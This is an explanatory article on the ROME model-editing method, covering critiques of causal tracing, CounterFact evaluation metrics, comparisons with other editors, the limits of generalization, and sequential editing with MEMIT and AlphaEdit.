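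Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each one through the MLP modules, restoring five layers at a time, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

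They then used regression to predict how well an edit would work:

| Information used | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's high success rate probably accounts for part of this result. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored the edits on reworded prompts, where ROME succeeds less often. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and another way of locating facts.

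They also made the editing task more like causal tracing. In some versions, the edit had to erase or strengthen the true answer. In another, it had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. The relationship was clearest in the version with noise, but even there, editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose the layer.

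Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model's states carry information about a fact, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. To explain the difference, they suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". ROME's search for $v_*$ may also help explain it, because the search runs through all the later layers and can therefore find a value strong enough to outweigh any "Seattle" that those layers still add.

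This explanation is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. Meng and colleagues relied on the finding that swapping layers has little effect, but Hase and colleagues point to evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model, and they leave the question open.

The result removes one of the ROME paper's arguments. If an edit at layer 6 works just as well for a fact that tracing places in layers 16 to 20, the edit's success can't show that the old fact was at layer 6. The tracing evidence for MLP modules at the last subject token remains, and Hase and colleagues accept it. They also note that ROME works better on average at that token than at others, though nobody had checked this for individual facts.

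Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions, and Bau's course covers the criticism. In their course notes, Kowshik and Feucht present it partly as a finding that ROME's edits are often incomplete or have unintended effects. But Hase and colleagues' argument depends on the edits working at nearly every layer.

Experiments that remove modules instead of editing them also support the storage hypothesis. Kowshik and Feucht describe a 2023 study in which Geva and three other researchers set the outputs of MLP or attention modules to zero across ten layers, then measured how many words related to the subject the model could still recall at the subject's position. Removing the MLP outputs reduced that number by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention. This shows that recall depends on MLP modules over a range of layers, but not that any one of them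 stores a particular fact.

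## Whether the edited model knows the fact, and what the edit does not reach

At 36:45 the discussion turns to what it would mean for an edited model to know the new fact, beyond giving the answer ROME's search was built to produce. Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from saying it, because someone can recite a sentence by rote, while knowledge carries over to other contexts.

In Meng and Bau's example, the false fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They state it in one sentence and use that sentence to compute a rank-one edit to GPT-J. The edited model then treats the tower as being in Rome even when the prompt doesn't look much like the original sentence. It does this when the prompt is about traveling to the tower from Berlin. When asked what is near the tower, it suggests places in Rome before it mentions the city by name.

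The researchers score an edit on three properties:

- Efficacy is success on the edited prompt itself, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in".
- Generalization is success on other wordings of the same fact.
- Specificity is the absence of changes to other facts. Other landmarks in Paris should stay in Paris.

Efficacy alone would show only that the model says the fact. Meng and colleagues call the other two the hallmarks of knowledge.

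Both depend on the model's output, so they test which information the model uses, not just what its neurons contain. Bau also draws this distinction in a later interview with Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*.

### ROME against other editors

Discussion of the experiments starts at 39:00 in the video. Meng and colleagues first edited GPT-2 XL using 10,000 records from zsRE, an existing set of factual questions. Each record has a fact to insert, a rewording of it and an unrelated fact.

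Meng and Bau compared ROME with fine-tuning and with two hypernetworks, KE and MEND. The fine-tuning changes a single layer, and a constrained version limits how far each weight can move. A hypernetwork is a separate network trained to predict the weight changes that an edit needs.

ROME gave the right answer to 99.8% of the edited prompts and 88.1% of the reworded ones, compared with 99.6% and 82.1% for fine-tuning. A version of MEND trained on zsRE-style data did better than ROME on rewordings, at 99.3%. The specificity scores were hardly informative because the unrelated facts came from such a wide range of subjects that an edit was unlikely to affect them. Every editor scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, close to the unedited model's 24.2%.

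Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to make the test harder. Its 21,919 records contain false statements to which the model initially assigns a much lower probability than the true ones. Each record has two reworded prompts and ten "neighborhood" prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is correct. For an edit that changes a subject's location from Paris to Rome, the neighborhood prompts would be about other things in Paris, because the edit is most likely to damage the model's answers about those.

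An edit passes on the original or a reworded prompt if the new object is more probable than the old one, $P[o^*] > P[o^c]$. On neighborhood prompts, the old object has to stay ahead. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three pass rates:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{ES} + \frac{1}{PS} + \frac{1}{NS}}$$

Here $ES$, $PS$ and $NS$ are the pass rates for efficacy, paraphrases and neighborhood prompts. A harmonic mean is low if any one of them is low, so an editor can't make up for damaged neighbors with perfect efficacy. The tests used 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J:

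| Model | Editor | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
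| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Most of the editing methods could insert the false answer. Except for ROME, they either failed on rewordings or also gave the new answer for neighboring subjects. Only ROME did well on all three measures, though it still lowered specificity by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J.

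The pass rule is lenient, since an edit can pass even if a third answer is more probable than both the new object and the old one. That hardly matters for the edited prompts, where the new object's probability in GPT-2 XL was on average 97.9 percentage points higher than the old one's. On reworded prompts, the average gap was 62.7 points.

Meng and colleagues also examined longer generated text after changing the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and had invented the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. After the same edit with KE, the model kept repeating the word "medicine" and moved Millikan into medicine too.

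Fifteen volunteers compared text generated after 50 facts were inserted with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. The automatic fluency measure, which mainly detects repetition, had shown almost no difference between the two.

### Editing the late site

Meng and colleagues also tried an edit in a different place, changing attention weights at the late site, where the model reads out its answer at the end of the prompt. This edit produced the clearest case of a model stating a fact without knowing it. It had fair efficacy and specificity but failed completely on reworded prompts, because the model had only learned to finish one particular sentence.

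This fits the idea that the late site only passes on facts about the subject. The model's state at the end of the prompt depends heavily on the wording, so a change tied to that state may not apply to a different sentence.

However, the comparison changes both the position in the prompt and the kind of module. Meng and colleagues also used ROME to edit MLP weights at other tokens, and those edits worked less well than edits at the last subject token. The position therefore matters even when the kind of module stays the same.

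### An edit needs the subject's name

CounterFact's reworded prompts all keep the same subject and relation. They test whether the model still produces the new fact when the wording changes, but not whether it can retrieve the fact from a prompt about a different subject or relation.

An edited model often can't recall the new fact in reverse. Meng and colleagues state that edits are directional. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" are separate associations in the model, so changing both takes two edits.

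An edit affects only tokens whose keys overlap with the edited key. A prompt about travel to the Eiffel Tower contains the tower's name, so the module computes nearly the same key and returns the new value. A prompt about the sights of Rome produces other keys, so the module does not return the new value.

After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 still brings up the Colosseum when a prompt about Rome doesn't name the tower, and it can still bring up the Eiffel Tower when prompted about Paris. The model now places the tower in either city, depending on how the question is worded. An edit can also fail when the prompt describes the subject instead of naming it. If an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model answers "English" when the prompt names her, but still answers "French" when the prompt identifies her only through one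 of her films.

The edit also doesn't follow the boundaries of a concept. An edit to what cheese is made from had no effect on the French word "fromage", but it lowered the probability of "milk" for cheddar, feta and other cheeses. One would expect this if the keys for these English words overlap and the key for "fromage" is further away.

Near the end of the video, Meng and Bau discuss how edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues released their code, dataset and interactive notebooks, so viewers could try their own edits.

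### What should follow from a changed fact

If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would also be in Italy, and a visitor would pay Italian sales tax on the ticket. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) called such consequences the ripple effects of an edit. Benchmarks now often test for them with a portability score, which measures whether the model can use the new fact in further reasoning.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives portability scores for newer models on ELKEN, a dataset in which the edits concern events. It also scores locality, another name for specificity:

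| Model | Editor | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 5.92 | 43.75 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ROME | 2.41 | 19.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 7.08 | 56.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ROME | 17.38 | 23.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 14.60 | 40.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 9.01 | 48.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ROME | 12.91 | 22.21 |
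| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AlphaEdit | 14.25 | 39.76 |

With single edits, ROME raised portability in two of the three models, but never above 18, and locality fell by more than half in all three. AlphaEdit, a later method related to ROME that tries to leave the outputs for existing keys unchanged, did less damage, but its portability wasn't much higher. An event can change many facts at once, so ELKEN is a harder test than editing the single associations ROME was designed for. Even so, ROME's specificity on CounterFact doesn't carry over to ELKEN.

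Meng and colleagues also note that after a successful edit, the model generates plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence and are probably false. For example, it credits Pierre Curie with a vaccine. This is consistent with a career in medicine, which counts in the edit's favor, but the vaccine was not part of the edit. They advise against relying on language models as an authoritative source of facts where mistakes would be serious.

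### Answers the model has to write by itself

Other researchers adopted ROME's tests and changed the scoring. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether the near-perfect results that had become common would carry over to ordinary question answering. They assembled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three popular question-answering datasets, and edited models to correct their wrong answers.

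On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods fixed an average of 38.5% of the errors, compared with the usual figure of about 96% in earlier evaluations. ROME fixed 58.5%, its successor MEMIT 55.2% and a form of fine-tuning 61.1%, but GRACE, a newer method that adds a separate memory to the model, fixed only 1.2%.

Harder questions explain little of the gap, since scores on zsRE and CounterFact also dropped under the new evaluation. Yang and colleagues attribute most of it to two practices in the earlier tests. The first is teacher forcing, in which the test supplies each correct token before the model predicts the next. If the right answer to a question about the photographer Grete Stern's husband is "Horacio Coppola", a model that would have started with the wrong first name can still get credit for "Coppola". The second is cutting off the output at the length of the right answer, which hides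 anything false that the model would write after that point.

Two smaller differences add to this. The older tests used only the question from the edit, but real prompts usually include other text, such as instructions. Adding such text lowered ROME's score on Llama-3-8b from 98.5% to 93.0%. The older tests also gave partial credit for matching some of the answer's tokens. Yang and colleagues instead let the model write until it stopped and had another language model judge the result.

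ROME's results on CounterFact show what this does to the claim of generalization:

| Model | Edited prompt, older scoring (%) | Edited prompt, free answer (%) | Reworded prompt, older scoring (%) | Reworded prompt, free answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 99.6 | 83.6 | 45.2 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7b | 96.5 | 86.6 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8b | 99.9 | 87.7 | 42.2 | 49.1 |

Here "older scoring" means teacher forcing and token matching, not the original paper's comparison of two probabilities. The edits still work on most of the edited prompts, but on reworded prompts the model gives the new answer less than half the time, however the researchers score it. The 96.4% in the original paper came from a different model and an easier test, which was whether the new answer was more probable than the old one. Both results could hold for the same edit, because "Rome" may become more probable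 than "Paris" while the model's first choice is something else.

Longer answers are also a problem in models that fill in masked tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that edits of this type succeed there when the new object is a single token but get steadily worse as the object gets longer.

### One edit after another

All the results so far are for one edit at a time. Keeping a model up to date would take many edits, and each ROME edit changes the matrix that the next one starts from.

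Some of the early failures came from a flaw in the code. The original implementation used keys inconsistently, so Yang and colleagues used a corrected version, R-ROME. Akshat Gupta and colleagues had proposed the correction in 2024 in *Rebuilding ROME*, a paper on why models collapse during a series of edits. The denominator of $\Lambda$, $(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*$, is always positive if both keys are the same. If the code uses an averaged key in one place and a key from a single prompt in the other, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the change to the matrix very large.

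The correction doesn't make ROME suitable for large numbers of edits. Meng, Sharma and colleagues designed MEMIT for that purpose. It spreads the change over several layers and computes thousands of edits together. It also relaxes ROME's demand that the matrix return each new value exactly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the objective as

$$\lambda_1 \|(W_0 + \Delta)K_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{new}}\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|(W_0 + \Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

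$W_0$ is the original matrix and $\Delta$ is the change to it. The first term, weighted by $\lambda_1$, is the error on the new facts, and the second, weighted by $\lambda_2$, is the error on the old ones. As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the edit has to fit the new facts exactly, as in ROME.

MEMIT works well when all the edits are available at the start, but news arrives over time. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in sequence, and the average success rate of the methods they tested fell to about 10%. Liu and colleagues made up to 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. When they applied the edits one by one, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down after 2,000, and the model could also no longer classify the sentiment of a sentence. When they applied the edits in batches, editing still worked at 10,000.

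Liu and colleagues explain the difference by how far the weights can drift. If a method doesn't account for its earlier edits, each new one can add a change of similar size, so the total change can grow in proportion to the number of edits, $t$. AlphaEdit and similar methods also protect the keys of past edits. As protected keys accumulate, each new change has to be smaller. It shrinks roughly as $1/t$, so the total grows like $\log t$. A batch solution fits all the new facts at once, and its total change has a limit that doesn't depend on $t$.

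They therefore derived an update that takes one edit at a time and produces the same matrix as making all the edits so far in one batch. It keeps a running total of the keys and computes each new key and value from a copy of the original weights. The match is exact, apart from rounding errors, for a single layer or for several layers edited independently. If changes to one layer alter the keys of the next, as in the original MEMIT, the result may differ from the batch solution.

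With this update, a version of MEMIT got through 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B:

| Dataset | Edits | Success (%) | Generalization (%) | Locality (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
| zsRE | 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 |
| zsRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

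The model stays usable, and nine in ten edits still work at the end. But reworded CounterFact prompts get the new answer only about half the time, even after the first 1,000 edits. Locality on CounterFact is very low from the first measurement. Since that measurement comes after 1,000 edits, it doesn't show how much of the low score is damage from the edits and how much comes from questions the unedited model would have failed anyway.
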